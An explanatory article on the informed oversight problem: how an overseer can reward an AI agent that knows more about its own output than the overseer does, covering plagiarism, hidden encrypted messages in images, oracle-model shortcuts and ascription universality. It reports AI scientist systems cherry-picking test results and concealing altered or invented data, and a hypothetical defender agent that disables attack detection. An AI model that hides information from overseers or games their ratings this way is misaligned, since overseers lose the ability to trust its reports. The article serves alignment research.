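# The informed oversight problem: rewarding an AI system that knows more about its output than its overseer does

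## What the informed oversight problem is

The informed oversight problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their users want. It arises when an overseer (a person, another AI system, or both together) trains an AI system by rating its outputs. Because the system made the output, it may have information about it that the overseer lacks. For example, the system may have produced an essay by rewording someone else's. An overseer who doesn't know this may rate the essay highly, which trains the system to copy. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, named the problem in 2016 and asked how the overseer could still give ratings that train the system to do its best.

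### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent produces an output and receives a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training therefore strengthens whatever earns reward, including tricks that the designers never thought of. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes an agent that plays a video game and is rewarded according to its score. If the agent finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will switch to exploiting the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that the programmers care about.

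Essays and research plans don't come with a score, as games do, so somebody has to judge them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or rank a sample of outputs. Developers usually fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements, which then scores the agent's outputs during training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes this approach as a research direction for building agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". But the raters can only judge what they can see. If they could not tell a copied essay from an original one, the reward model can learn little about the difference from their judgements.

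### The agent, the overseer and the true value

Christiano's version reduces the problem to a game with two players. The agent, A, receives an input x (a request, for example) and produces an output y. The overseer, B, looks at both and gives a rating, B(x, y), which is A's reward. The true value, U(x, y), is how good the output really is by the user's standards. Nobody can observe U directly, and the rating is only the overseer's estimate of it.

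The aim is to choose the ratings so that an agent pursuing reward makes its best effort to maximise U. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, states the goal in much the same terms. A weak agent that has to write a novel will write a weak one, which is acceptable because the goal requires only its best effort. The ratings fail if they teach the agent to produce something worse when it could have produced something better and had the information to see that it was better.

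Christiano assumes that the overseer, B, is aligned, meaning that it wants what the user wants. He also assumes that B reasons better than the agent, A, and is generally better informed. Such an overseer fits his wider plan, amplification, in which a slower and more capable overseer, with more computing power to spend on each question, trains a faster agent. These assumptions set aside worries about foolish or corrupt judges. The next section examines a proof that ratings are enough if the overseer's estimate of each output's value is good enough from the agent's point of view.

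An overseer that is more capable than the agent in general may still know less about a particular output y, because the agent gained evidence about y while computing it that the overseer may never have had. The information gap is whatever the agent knows about the value of its output that the overseer does not. "Knows" can mean only that the process that produced y used a fact that bears on how good y is.

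### Plagiarism, and why cleverness does not help

Christiano's example is an agent that has to make an original picture. Taylor and colleagues use an agent that writes a novel, which is easier to follow. The agent has been trained on a large corpus of human fiction and has to write something new. It can compose a story, or it can take a little-known book from the corpus, change the names, reword the sentences and hand that in. The second option is worth little or nothing to the user, who wants original work, but the overseer sees only the finished text.

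Suppose the agent's own best story is worth 5 out of 10, while the disguised book reads like a 9 but is worth 0. An overseer who can't tell copies from original work gives the copy 9 and the honest attempt 5, so after enough rounds the agent copies. Marking down brilliant stories only partly solves this. If the overseer assumes that half of all brilliant stories are copies and rates each one 4.5, this agent does better with its honest 5. But a more talented agent that could write an original 9 would also get 4.5 for it, so it would earn a higher rating by submitting a mediocre story.

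A cleverer overseer would judge plot and style better and could quickly compare two books side by side, but it wouldn't know which book to compare the agent's with. The agent needs only one source to produce a derivative work, while an overseer trying to rule out that a work is derivative has to consider everything the agent might have drawn on. Taylor and colleagues imagine a rewriting scheme that a text search would miss but that would be obvious to anyone who had both novels. They note, citing Christiano, that a cleverer overseer is not enough, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect.

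They also give a starker case, in which the agent draws pictures of cats and may hide an encrypted message to a third party in the lowest-order bits of the image. In a picture with no message, those bits would be random. Without the third party's private key, even an overseer more intelligent than the agent has no effective way to tell whether a picture contains a message.

Arbital describes a milder, related problem in which an agent submits part of a solution to a Sudoku grid that has many valid solutions. The overseer can solve the grid too, but most of its solutions will not match the agent's fragment, so it cannot tell whether the fragment belongs to any full solution. The agent could settle this by showing the rest of its grid. A commenter on the entry pointed out that this kind of fix is not available for the cat pictures, because there can be a short proof that a picture is bad but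 not that it is good. This difference matters for proposals to have the agent explain itself, which are discussed in "Asking the agent to show its work".

Christiano argued in 2016 that switching to another training method does not solve the problem. One alternative is imitation, in which a discriminator is trained to tell the agent's pictures from the overseer's, and the agent is rewarded for fooling it. The discriminator then has to recognise a copied picture, which is the original problem. It is arguably worse off than the overseer, because it can't be shown the agent's inner workings without revealing whose picture it is judging. Another method is to infer the overseer's values from its behaviour and train the agent on the result. If the result is a function that scores outputs, that function is a new overseer with the same blind spot.

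### Plagiarism in AI-written research

The example now has a real counterpart. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by language models and look for sources that the documents had copied. Of these, 36 were new proposals from a published idea-generating system, and 14 were documents that earlier projects had presented as examples of their work. The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with an existing method). Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the researchers whose work had apparently been copied, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including cases where those researchers could not be reached raises the figure to 36%.

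One of the confirmed copies came from a study in which other experts, who did not suspect plagiarism, compared AI-written and human-written proposals. They found the AI-written ones more novel on the whole and missed this copy. The proposal had renamed parts of the source paper's work, calling its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph".

A second experiment in the same paper separates the overseer's two jobs. Gupta and Pruthi had a language model write disguised versions of 480 existing papers and tested whether automated checks could catch them.

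| What the checker had to work with | Share of copies caught |
|---|---|
| The copy and its source, side by side | 89% (both models tested) |
| The copy and a search engine for papers | 51% and 69% |
| The copy alone, with only the model's own memory | 1% and 33% |

A commercial plagiarism service and an academic search system caught none of the 36 copies they were tested on. So comparing a copy with its source was fairly easy, but finding the source was the main difficulty, much as in the thought experiment. The test could not measure false alarms because every item in it was a copy.

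This is good evidence for the overseer's half of the problem but weak evidence for the agent's half. The experts were told to presume plagiarism, which may have inflated their first scores, although confirmation by the source authors corrects for much of that. The expert study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it cannot show that people copy less. Most importantly, it does not establish whether the models had any internal trace of what they were copying. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that misattribution is built into the way language models generate text, so they reuse ideas without supplying the citations that would expose the reuse. If a model has lost track of the source altogether, it knows no more about the source than the overseer does, and there is no information gap in the strict sense.

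Detection has also improved. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) introduces a check that tests a proposal claim by claim instead of judging it whole. It caught 97% of disguised papers and wrongly rejected only 1.5% of ideas that researchers later carried out. This gap may be closing for published research because the missing evidence is in a public archive and the overseer knows what offence to look for. Neither is true of the cat pictures, and Taylor and colleagues stress that plagiarism is just one of many hard-to-detect ways an agent's behaviour can depart from what its designers intended.

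### Where the problem came from

Christiano described the problem in blog posts in 2016. It grew out of his proposal for "approval-directed" agents, which take the actions their overseer would rate most highly. The proposal only works if the overseer's ratings are good enough to determine what the agent does.

Later in 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, made informed oversight one of the eight topics in its agenda, written by Taylor and colleagues. They put the question a little differently from Christiano, asking how we can train systems to take actions that overseers can accurately assess, as well as actions that are good. They wrote that a solution should count as unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the agent never discovering some fact or never hitting on some strategy. They also surveyed methods for making AI systems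 more transparent and concluded that none yet dealt with a highly capable system that might manipulate its supervisors.

Christiano later added a note that the problem no longer seemed to him the most serious one, but he did write a newer post on informed oversight. In the discussion around that post, he said that being able to work out everything the agent knows about the quality of an action is a prerequisite both for rewards that encourage the right behaviour and for the search for inputs on which an agent would behave unacceptably.

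### The difference from costly feedback

Informed oversight is easily confused with scalable oversight, a related problem from the same year. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave that name to the case where good feedback exists but takes too many resources to give often. Many later writers use the phrase more loosely, for the supervision of any system that is hard to supervise. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. The user could spend a few hours inspecting the office and then say how happy they were with the work. Nobody can do that after every training run, so the robot learns mostly from signals that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

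Part of their answer is to combine a few thorough inspections with many quick checks, and to have the robot learn when the quick ones can be trusted. The robot then has no reason to sweep a mess under the rug, because doing so would make the user's first impression a poor guide to the careful verdict. This scheme assumes that the careful verdict is right. In informed oversight that assumption is in doubt, because the overseer may inspect for as long as it likes and still miss a problem. Taylor and colleagues make the same distinction. Their problem concerns systems that are complex and potentially deceptive, and it can arise even when feedback is easy to obtain.

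The line between this problem and costly feedback is not perfectly sharp. An overseer with unlimited time could in principle compare a suspicious novel with every book in existence, which would make plagiarism a very extreme case of costly feedback. The encrypted message is a cleaner example, since no realistic budget helps. If ten times the reviewing time would change the ratings, someone designing such training can conclude that costly feedback is at least part of the problem.

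### Is it a serious worry?

One reader of Christiano's posts said that he had never understood the motivation, because it was unclear why it should matter whether an AI can make original art. Christiano answered with a hypothetical agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The owner gives it a high reward whenever it looks as though no attack took place. Training therefore favours actions that lead the owner to conclude there was no attack, including disabling whatever would have revealed one. Full visibility would not be enough to stop this, because the owner might watch every bit that crosses the network and still not understand what the bits do. Even a mundane gap in understanding could hide an attack. The worry here differs from the loss of originality in the art example, because the owner's ratings reward the agent for keeping the owner from detecting attacks.

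The reader then asked why the overseer could not just give low ratings to actions it does not understand. Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer who forbids them gives up much of what makes a capable agent useful, while less careful competitors keep it. He added that no clean class of fully understood actions exists, because almost any action has some consequences the overseer can foresee and others it cannot.

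An overseer who compromises by accepting a puzzling action once it has been seen to work repeats the mistake of the computer system's owner, who rewarded a result that only looked good. Alternatively, the overseer could reward only actions that it can itself expect to turn out well. Christiano granted that this removes some of the danger but makes the agent less capable. He added that even this overseer will often expect an action to turn out well because similar actions have worked before, and will then be rewarding actions it doesn't understand. The exchange did not settle the disagreement over how much capability a developer should give up to stay within what the overseer understands.

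### When the overseer is the weaker party

The problem as posed in 2016 assumes a stronger overseer than many AI systems now have. People rate work in fields the model knows better than they do, or spend minutes on the output of a long task. Cheaper models score the work of more expensive ones. Garber, Subramani and colleagues make a similar point in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* about research on whether an AI system would let people switch it off. Earlier theory assumed that humans know everything the AI knows, but in practice humans have limited information and the AI may have a lot of private information.

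Using another model as the rater does not restore the assumption. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, had language models and human experts judge research questions written by models. The AI judges consistently rated the questions as highly novel, contrary to the experts, and favoured them even more when comparing them directly with questions from real papers. They also often missed that a question was narrow or closely tied to its source, unless they were explicitly tested on that. An agent trained on such ratings would learn to produce questions that AI judges favour and experts do not.

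Even an expert overseer cannot detect some facts by looking at one output at a time. For example, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the literature and still all follow a few templates.

With a weaker overseer, the agent still has private evidence about the particular output, as in Christiano's game, but it may also have general knowledge and skill that the overseer lacks. If a strong, aligned overseer cannot detect the hidden message, a weaker one cannot either, so the problems found in the original setting remain. The solutions may not work, because a scheme that relies on the overseer to follow the agent's explanation or see through attempted manipulation was designed for an overseer who reasons better than the agent. A developer has to check whether such a scheme still works with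 the available raters.

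## When an overseer's ratings are a sound reward

Ratings can often be wrong and still train an agent well, as long as the agent can't tell in advance which ratings will be too high. Christiano argued in a 2016 post on the problem that the agent can't do this when the overseer has all of the agent's evidence and more. He treats both as Bayesian reasoners, meaning they hold their beliefs as probabilities and revise them when they see new evidence.

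### The argument for trusting the ratings

Suppose that an output is either good, with a true value of 1, or bad, with a true value of 0. An agent that is 70% sure its output is good expects a value of 0.7. The overseer has the same evidence and also runs a test, which 90% of good outputs pass and 20% of bad ones. There are two possible results:

- The output passes, which the agent thinks 69% likely (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). The overseer is then 91% sure that the output is good and rates it 0.91.
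- The output fails, which the agent thinks 31% likely. The overseer then rates it 0.23.

The two ratings, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.7, which is the agent's own estimate. The test will raise or lower the overseer's rating, but the agent can't predict a shift in either direction on average. If it could, it would already have changed its own estimate.

The same holds in general. Write F for the agent's evidence and G for whatever the overseer has on top of it. The overseer's rating is its expectation of the true value given both, E[U | F, G]. The agent has only F, so the rating it expects is

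E[ E[U | F, G] | F ] = E[U | F],

which is its own expectation of the true value. Probability theorists call this the law of iterated expectations. It applies to every output the agent might produce, so the output with the highest expected rating is also the one that the agent expects to be most valuable. An agent that cares only about reward will therefore do its best for the user.

Training favours better outputs if ratings match the true value on average for every kind of output that the agent's internal processing can tell apart. The agent doesn't need explicit beliefs for this to hold.

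The argument also assumes that the agent and the overseer start from the same prior beliefs. Suppose the overseer had initially thought the output only 50% likely to be good. After the same test it would give a rating of 0.82 or 0.11, and the agent would expect 0.6 instead of 0.7. This changes the agent's choices only if the overseer is more sceptical about some kinds of output than others, because equal scepticism about everything leaves the ranking of outputs the same. Even then, the agent's prior may be the inaccurate one.

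An overseer's ratings are a sound reward if the overseer has all of the agent's evidence, but a weaker condition is enough. According to Arbital, the rating only has to be an "efficient" estimate of the true value relative to the agent. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines this as an estimate whose direction of error you can't predict within some domain. Its main comparison is with share prices, which can be badly wrong and later correct sharply, though hardly anyone can reliably predict which ones will fall.

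Errors in an overseer's ratings are harmless if the agent can't predict them. An overseer might misjudge half of all essays by a wide margin, but an agent that can't tell which ones the overseer will overrate has nothing to exploit. Ratings from an overseer who rarely errs can still be an unsound reward if the agent can spot the exceptions. A developer can ask whether someone with the agent's information could bet against the ratings and win.

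### What the agent learns by thinking

Now suppose the agent goes over its work and finds a flaw. Its confidence that the output is good drops from 70% to 20%. The overseer misses the flaw and still gives the output a rating of 0.7. The agent also has another draft, which both it and the overseer consider 50% likely to be good. The flawed draft earns the higher rating, 0.7 against 0.5, although the agent considers the other draft more likely to be good, 50% against 20%.

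The agent may have found the flaw using only data that the overseer also had, such as the request and the files. Christiano calls such a finding a logical observation, meaning that the agent learns something by computing instead of by looking at the world. The Bayesian argument doesn't cover this case, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its evidence. Real agents and overseers have limited computing power, so they often learn by thinking.

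ARC (the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded) gives the example of the sixth decimal digit of √101. Most mathematicians don't know this digit, and before calculating it, their best estimate is 4.5, the average of the digits from 0 to 9. Calculating it gives 5, so their estimate changes without any new information from outside.

So an overseer that receives all of the agent's data still doesn't have all of the agent's evidence. It also needs the results of the agent's computations, or a way to repeat them. Repeating them is easy with √101, because the question shows what to calculate. It is much harder if the finished output gives no sign of which calculation would expose a problem.

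ARC has looked for a version of the law of iterated expectations that would hold for reasoners with limited computing power. The starting principle is that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. One way to make this precise is to require the errors to average zero over a range of problems, given the arguments that the estimator has seen. ARC rejected that version after running into obstacles even on two fairly simple mathematical problems, and left open what the right version is. A solution would still not be enough for oversight, because the agent has done its own calculations and might predict errors that the overseer can't. In later work on universality, covered in "How much an overseer would have to know", Christiano tries to state what the overseer would need.

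### Why overrated outputs are the dangerous ones

An agent that knows more than its overseer is not always a serious problem. Suppose the overseer rates a draft at 0.7, but the agent has found that it is almost certainly good, with an expected value of 0.95. The agent may then submit another draft that both it and the overseer value at 0.75. The user loses 0.2 of expected value but still gets a draft as good as its rating.

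It is worse when the agent has found a draft that the overseer overrates, as in the case above. The user receives a draft worth 0.2 that was rated 0.7, and training makes such outputs more common. Overrating and underrating don't cancel out, because an agent that seeks high ratings will avoid underrated outputs and look for overrated ones.

This is also how a better-informed overseer can lose to a less capable agent. The overseer may know more than the agent about almost every output the agent could have produced. But the agent searches among these outputs rather than choosing one at random, so it is likely to submit one about which it has discovered something the overseer may not know.

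For example, suppose that an agent writes 20 drafts. Nineteen are worth 0.6, and the overseer would rate them correctly. The last has a hidden flaw that makes it worthless, but the overseer would rate it 0.9. The overseer's average error over all 20 drafts is only 0.045, but the agent submits only the draft that the overseer would rate highest, and the error on that draft is 0.9. Evaluators should therefore measure an overseer's accuracy on the outputs that the agent chooses to submit, and repeat the measurement as training changes those choices.

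### The oracle model

Christiano made the imbalance precise with a toy model based on a random oracle, an imaginary table of random entries. The agent and the overseer can both look up any entry, but neither can work one out by reasoning, so the number of lookups measures how hard a task is. A simplified version works as follows.

The agent receives a 20-bit string x and has to find a longer string y that matches it, meaning that the table's entry for y is x. There are 2²⁰ possible inputs, or about a million, so each guess has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of success, and an honest search takes about 2²⁰ lookups.

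The table also contains a shortcut. The agent can pick a random 160-bit seed z and look up x and z together to get a ready-made y that matches x. This shortcut corresponds to the little-known book in the plagiarism example. The user wants only strings from an honest search, so the true value is 1 for those and 0 for strings from the shortcut. If y is 400 bits long, about 2³⁸⁰ strings match x and at most 2¹⁶⁰ of them come from the shortcut, so an honest search will almost never produce a shortcut string by chance.

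| Task | Lookups needed |
|---|---|
| Agent finds y by honest search | About 2²⁰ (a million) |
| Agent takes the shortcut | 1 |
| Overseer checks that y matches x | 1 |
| Overseer exposes the shortcut from y alone | Up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) |
| Overseer exposes the shortcut from a log of the agent's lookups | 1 |

The overseer can easily confirm that y matches x, but a string from the shortcut looks like an honest one. To expose it, the overseer has to find the seed, which it can only do by trying seeds one after another. At a trillion lookups a second, trying them all would take more than a billion billion times the age of the universe. An overseer with a thousand times the agent's computing power is practically no better off than one with the same computing power as the agent.

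The overseer therefore has to give honest and shortcut strings the same rating. If the agent can make only 1,000 lookups per task, an honest search succeeds about once in 1,000 tasks, while the shortcut succeeds every time. Once the agent happens to find the shortcut, training will reinforce it.

The gap also grows quickly, because each extra bit in the seed adds almost no work for the agent but doubles the overseer's search. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly suggests that the time needed to embed a hidden message might grow only polynomially, while the time needed to detect it grows exponentially.

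A log of the agent's lookups would settle whether it used the shortcut. If the agent looked up x with a seed, the overseer can repeat that lookup and get y. If the log is complete and contains no such lookup, the agent didn't use the shortcut, which the overseer couldn't have established from y in any realistic amount of time. The log has to come from a source the agent can't edit.

Arbital discusses the general form of this remedy, in which the overseer sees the agent's thought processes as well as its output. The drawback is that the overseer then has to understand something about how the agent thinks. This is trivial in the oracle model, because every entry in the log has a plain meaning. But a neural network's computation consists of a huge number of arithmetic operations, and an overseer with a complete record of them may still not be able to tell what the network has found.

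*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes a method that needs no log. The agent would earn extra reward for high entropy, which means spreading its outputs over many strings. Honest strings vastly outnumber shortcut strings in the example above, so an agent that spread its outputs evenly over all matching strings would almost always be honest.

Christiano replied that a real agent would optimise this reward imperfectly and might just use the shortcut with a random seed each time, producing strings that look as varied as honest ones. The developer would need a second model to estimate how varied they really are, and that model would have the same blind spot as the overseer. The proposal also relies on bad outputs being rare, but in practice they may outnumber good ones. A good plan may have to get every step right, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step leaves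 the agent free to vary all the others. Saunders's proposal in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* relies on random audits and comes up again in "Penalising misconduct that audits only sometimes catch".

### Research papers and their logs

Records of real work are messier than the oracle's log, but they can help in the same way. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which plan experiments, run them and write a paper about the results. Both systems choose between experiments using an internal scoring step. Good practice is to make such choices without looking at results on the test data, because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck.

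The researchers gave the scoring step five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on all their results. They then reversed only the test scores. With the original scores, a system called The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the weakest training and validation results. After the reversal, it chose that candidate 49% of the time. The other system, Agent Laboratory, chose it 1% of the time before the reversal and 10% after.

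Someone who reads the finished paper sees a good test score but can't tell from it how many other scores the system saw and discarded. How much the score means depends on that number. This is the selection effect again, with the reader as the overseer.

The systems also changed their data and didn't always disclose it. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that no legitimate method should score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. In these runs it had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and its papers sometimes left this out. A reader who didn't know about the flipped labels would have had no reason to doubt the scores.

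The researchers then tested whether a language model could detect four kinds of flaw. For each kind they collected 200 projects, half of which had the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80% |
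| Misuse of metrics | 49% | 73.5% |
| Picking the best results afterwards | 53.5% | 70% |
| Overall | 51% | 74% |

With the paper alone, the checker did no better than chance. The logs and code helped a great deal, but they didn't settle the question as they would in the oracle model. Even with them, it wrongly flagged 30% of the projects that didn't have the flaw. The checker was a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model from 2025. A stronger model would probably make better use of the logs, but with the paper alone it still couldn't recover facts that the paper leaves out.

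The experiment also made the checker's task easier in one way. Some of the flaws rarely or never occurred naturally, so the researchers planted them by hand and altered the logs to match. They acknowledge that their method may not catch misconduct that never shows up in the logs.

### Which tasks an overseer can check in full

A designer of this kind of training can start by asking what makes an output valuable and whether the overseer can check all of those qualities. Tasks fall roughly into four types.

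| What the value depends on | Example | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A property that a reliable procedure can check | A formal proof | The output |
| A property that the agent can prove but the overseer can't easily work out | Part of a Sudoku solution | The output and the agent's proof |
| The absence of something that is hard to find | Software with no security holes | Help with finding flaws, or a view of how the agent made the output |
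| How the agent made the output | The result of an experiment, chosen from many | A complete record of the work |

Proof checking is the clearest case in which ratings are a sound reward. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, no human could digest that much, but a small program called the kernel can check that the logic has no gaps.

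What the AI noticed while finding a proof doesn't matter, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. The AI could gain from private knowledge only if it knew of a bug in the proof checker's kernel. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

Even here, the kernel checks only part of what a user may care about. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech news report, describes an extension of the proof that relies on three outside axioms. The code passed its checks, but somebody still had to confirm that the axioms match the published theorems they stand for. The report also describes two later versions of the original proof, one of 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. An agent rewarded only for proofs the kernel accepts would have no reason to write the readable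 version.

For the second type of task, the agent can supply the missing proof, as when it shows the rest of its Sudoku grid. Arbital illustrates how this differs from the third type with hash functions, which scramble a string in a way that is practically impossible to reverse. If the user wants the hash of a string that begins with 111, the agent can prove that it succeeded by providing the original string.

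If the user instead wants a result that did *not* come from any short string of that kind, an honest agent can pick its output at random, but it has nothing to show the overseer as proof. Requiring the agent to make a provably random choice would fix this case. According to Arbital, the fix probably wouldn't work for very different problems.

Original writing and pictures with no hidden message also belong to the third type, and so does most software. Showing that a program has no security holes can be very hard, but confirming a hole is usually easy once somebody points to it. An overseer can therefore gain a lot from a helper who looks for flaws, although failing to find any doesn't prove that there are none.

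Many tasks combine several types. If an agent writes a research paper, the overseer may be able to check the proofs and rerun the code, but it will need the logs to find out how many analyses the agent tried before choosing one. Without the logs, an agent that seeks high ratings can still gain by trying many analyses and reporting the luckiest, even if the overseer checks the other parts well.

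## How much an overseer would have to know

Christiano argued in 2019 that the overseer has to know everything the agent knows about how good its output is. Knowing more than the agent overall isn't enough, because the overseer may still lack a crucial fact that the agent has found.

One reader of Christiano's posts worried that such an overseer would have to reverse-engineer the whole agent. Training would then amount to programming the agent by hand, which can't compete with ordinary machine learning. Christiano replied that the overseer needs to know only what the agent knows, which is less than fully understanding how the agent works. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet fitting it by computer is much easier than designing it by hand.

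This answer requires defining what it means for a program to know something and for an overseer to know at least as much. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) attempts to define both. It calls the resulting property ascription universality and presents the definition as preliminary.

### Ascribing beliefs to a program

We find out what the overseer believes by asking it. If we ask whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) and it answers "probably", we take it to believe that there probably are. This works only if the overseer answers honestly and in a language we share.

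An agent may not answer honestly, and many programs can't answer questions at all. Christiano lists several other ways to ascribe beliefs to them:

- We can look for beliefs that would explain the program's answers, instead of taking the answers at face value.
- We can assume that the program has a goal and ask what it must believe for its behaviour to make sense. If a chess program wants to win and gives up a pawn, it presumably believes that the position is worth a pawn.
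- We can ask how the output depends on the facts. Suppose a program outputs 1 for the number 113327 and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime. Then there is a sense in which it knows that 113327 is prime.

These methods can disagree. If we assume that the chess program is trying to play like a human, we can infer from its moves what it believes about people. Christiano requires the overseer to compete with the beliefs that *any* reasonable method would ascribe to the agent, rather than picking one method as correct.

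A method is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard work itself. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that it knows the theorem. Christiano has no exact test for whether a method is reasonable, and he calls this the biggest source of informality in his definition.

### When one set of beliefs dominates another

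No overseer can meet the natural standard of having more accurate beliefs than the AI system on every question, because even true information sometimes moves an estimate the wrong way. For example, a forecaster who learns that a team's best player is injured will lower their estimate of the team's chances, but the team may still win.

Christiano therefore compares the two from the standpoint of an observer, such as a developer deciding whether to trust the overseer. Write E for the observer's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for those we ascribe to the agent. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's if

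E[ X | Φ(E₁, E₂) ] = E[ E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂) ]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. X could be the true value of an output. Φ is a piece of information about what the overseer and the agent believe. "Nice" means roughly that Φ is simple to define and concerns only finitely many beliefs, which helps to rule out paradoxes in which X depends on the overseer's own answer about X.

An observer who hears what the overseer and the agent each believe adopts the overseer's view. If the overseer puts a draft's value at about 0.7 and the agent puts it at about 0.2, the observer expects about 0.7.

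In the earlier example with these numbers, the agent had found a flaw that the overseer had missed. A developer who learned the agent's beliefs would trust the draft less, so the overseer's beliefs didn't dominate. But suppose the overseer also knew about the flaw and had good reason to think it harmless. The developer would then stay at 0.7 despite the agent's lower estimate. So the overseer's beliefs can dominate even when the agent disagrees, as long as the agent's opinion adds nothing to the overseer's.

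Dominance also depends on how the overseer reached its beliefs. Two overseers might give identical answers, one after careful work and the other by guessing. The observer could trust only the first, even if every guess were right.

The definition also requires the observer to trust the overseer over the observer's own beliefs, so the overseer has to know everything the observer knows. If a developer thinks of a random number, the overseer has to know it. Christiano considers this a defect and hopes that a better definition could rely on the idea of justified belief, though he notes that philosophers have long worked on that idea without getting far enough for this purpose. Without a better definition, any conclusion holds only from somebody's point of view. Google's engineers might conclude that their AI system serves its users well, while a user with different beliefs disagrees.

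### Ascription universality

No single overseer can dominate every program, because some program will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defines universality for a family of overseers, A[C], where C is the computation being judged, such as the agent, and A[C] is the overseer matched to it. (A no longer stands for the agent.) The family is ascription universal if, for every C, the beliefs that A[C] states dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C.

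Ideally A[C] would need only slightly more computing power than C, perhaps a fixed multiple of it. Christiano compares this to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine with a modest slowdown.

The idea has two versions. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and optimisation is perfect, so the overseer gets the best argument or advice without having to search for it. In the practical version, the overseer has a limited ability to search but can inspect the agent. If the agent is a neural network, the overseer might see its weights, activations and training examples.

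In the oracle model described earlier, an idealised overseer would be given the seed that exposes a shortcut string, while a practical overseer would need the log of the agent's lookups.

Christiano studies the idealised overseer first because he doesn't expect a practical overseer to be universal if its idealised counterpart isn't. If the idealised overseer is universal, the remaining question is whether access to the agent's internals can make up for a limited search. His candidates are forms of debate and amplification, which the section "Using a second AI system to inform the overseer" describes. He thought none of his practical proposals was plausibly universal without further mechanisms.

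Arbital had called for a solution to informed oversight that makes only weak assumptions about how the agent thinks. The definition of universality meets this requirement because it applies to any computation. But a practical overseer would still have to understand the particular network it was overseeing.

### Why universality would be enough

Suppose the overseer is universal with respect to the agent and rates each output y at the value it expects, E₁[U(y)]. The agent can produce y₁ or y₂ and chooses y₁. The argument that this is good news has three steps:

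1. The agent chooses whichever output earns the higher reward, so y₁ has the higher rating.
2. The rating is the overseer's expectation of the true value, so the overseer expects more from y₁ than from y₂.
3. The overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's from our standpoint, so we also expect more from y₁.

Step 3 applies the definition of dominance, where X is the difference in true value, U(y₁) − U(y₂), and Φ is the information that the overseer rates y₁ higher. Our expectation of X then equals our expectation of the overseer's estimate of X, which is positive.

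Step 3 requires more than ordinary trust in the overseer. A developer might trust an overseer's ratings of novels in general but doubt the rating of a particular novel after learning that an agent trained to get high ratings chose it, because the agent may know why the rating is too high. Dominance rules out this doubt, because nothing about the agent's beliefs would make the developer depart from the overseer's estimate.

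In the plagiarism example, the agent used a little-known book, so a reasonable method would ascribe to it the belief that its text follows that book. A universal overseer would know this too. It would rate the disguised copy 0 instead of 9, and it would rate the honest story 5, so the agent would do better by writing the honest story.

This argument covers facts that the agent discovers by computing, which the Bayesian argument in "When an overseer's ratings are a sound reward" does not. The overseer doesn't need the agent's evidence in any particular form, as long as the overseer's beliefs reflect everything the agent learned from it.

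Universality rules out an *expected* advantage for the agent over the overseer. If the agent proposes a computer design with a hidden back door, and we have reason to think that the back door will work, then the overseer knows about it. The agent might still fool the overseer by luck, if it makes an assumption that the overseer considers silly and the assumption turns out to be right.

Universality is a stricter condition than nobody being able to see a danger, because it must hold whatever we learn about the agent's and the overseer's beliefs. A developer who investigated those beliefs further would still find no reason to distrust the overseer. But universality offers no protection against any dangers the developer could not recognise even with that information.

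### What the argument assumes

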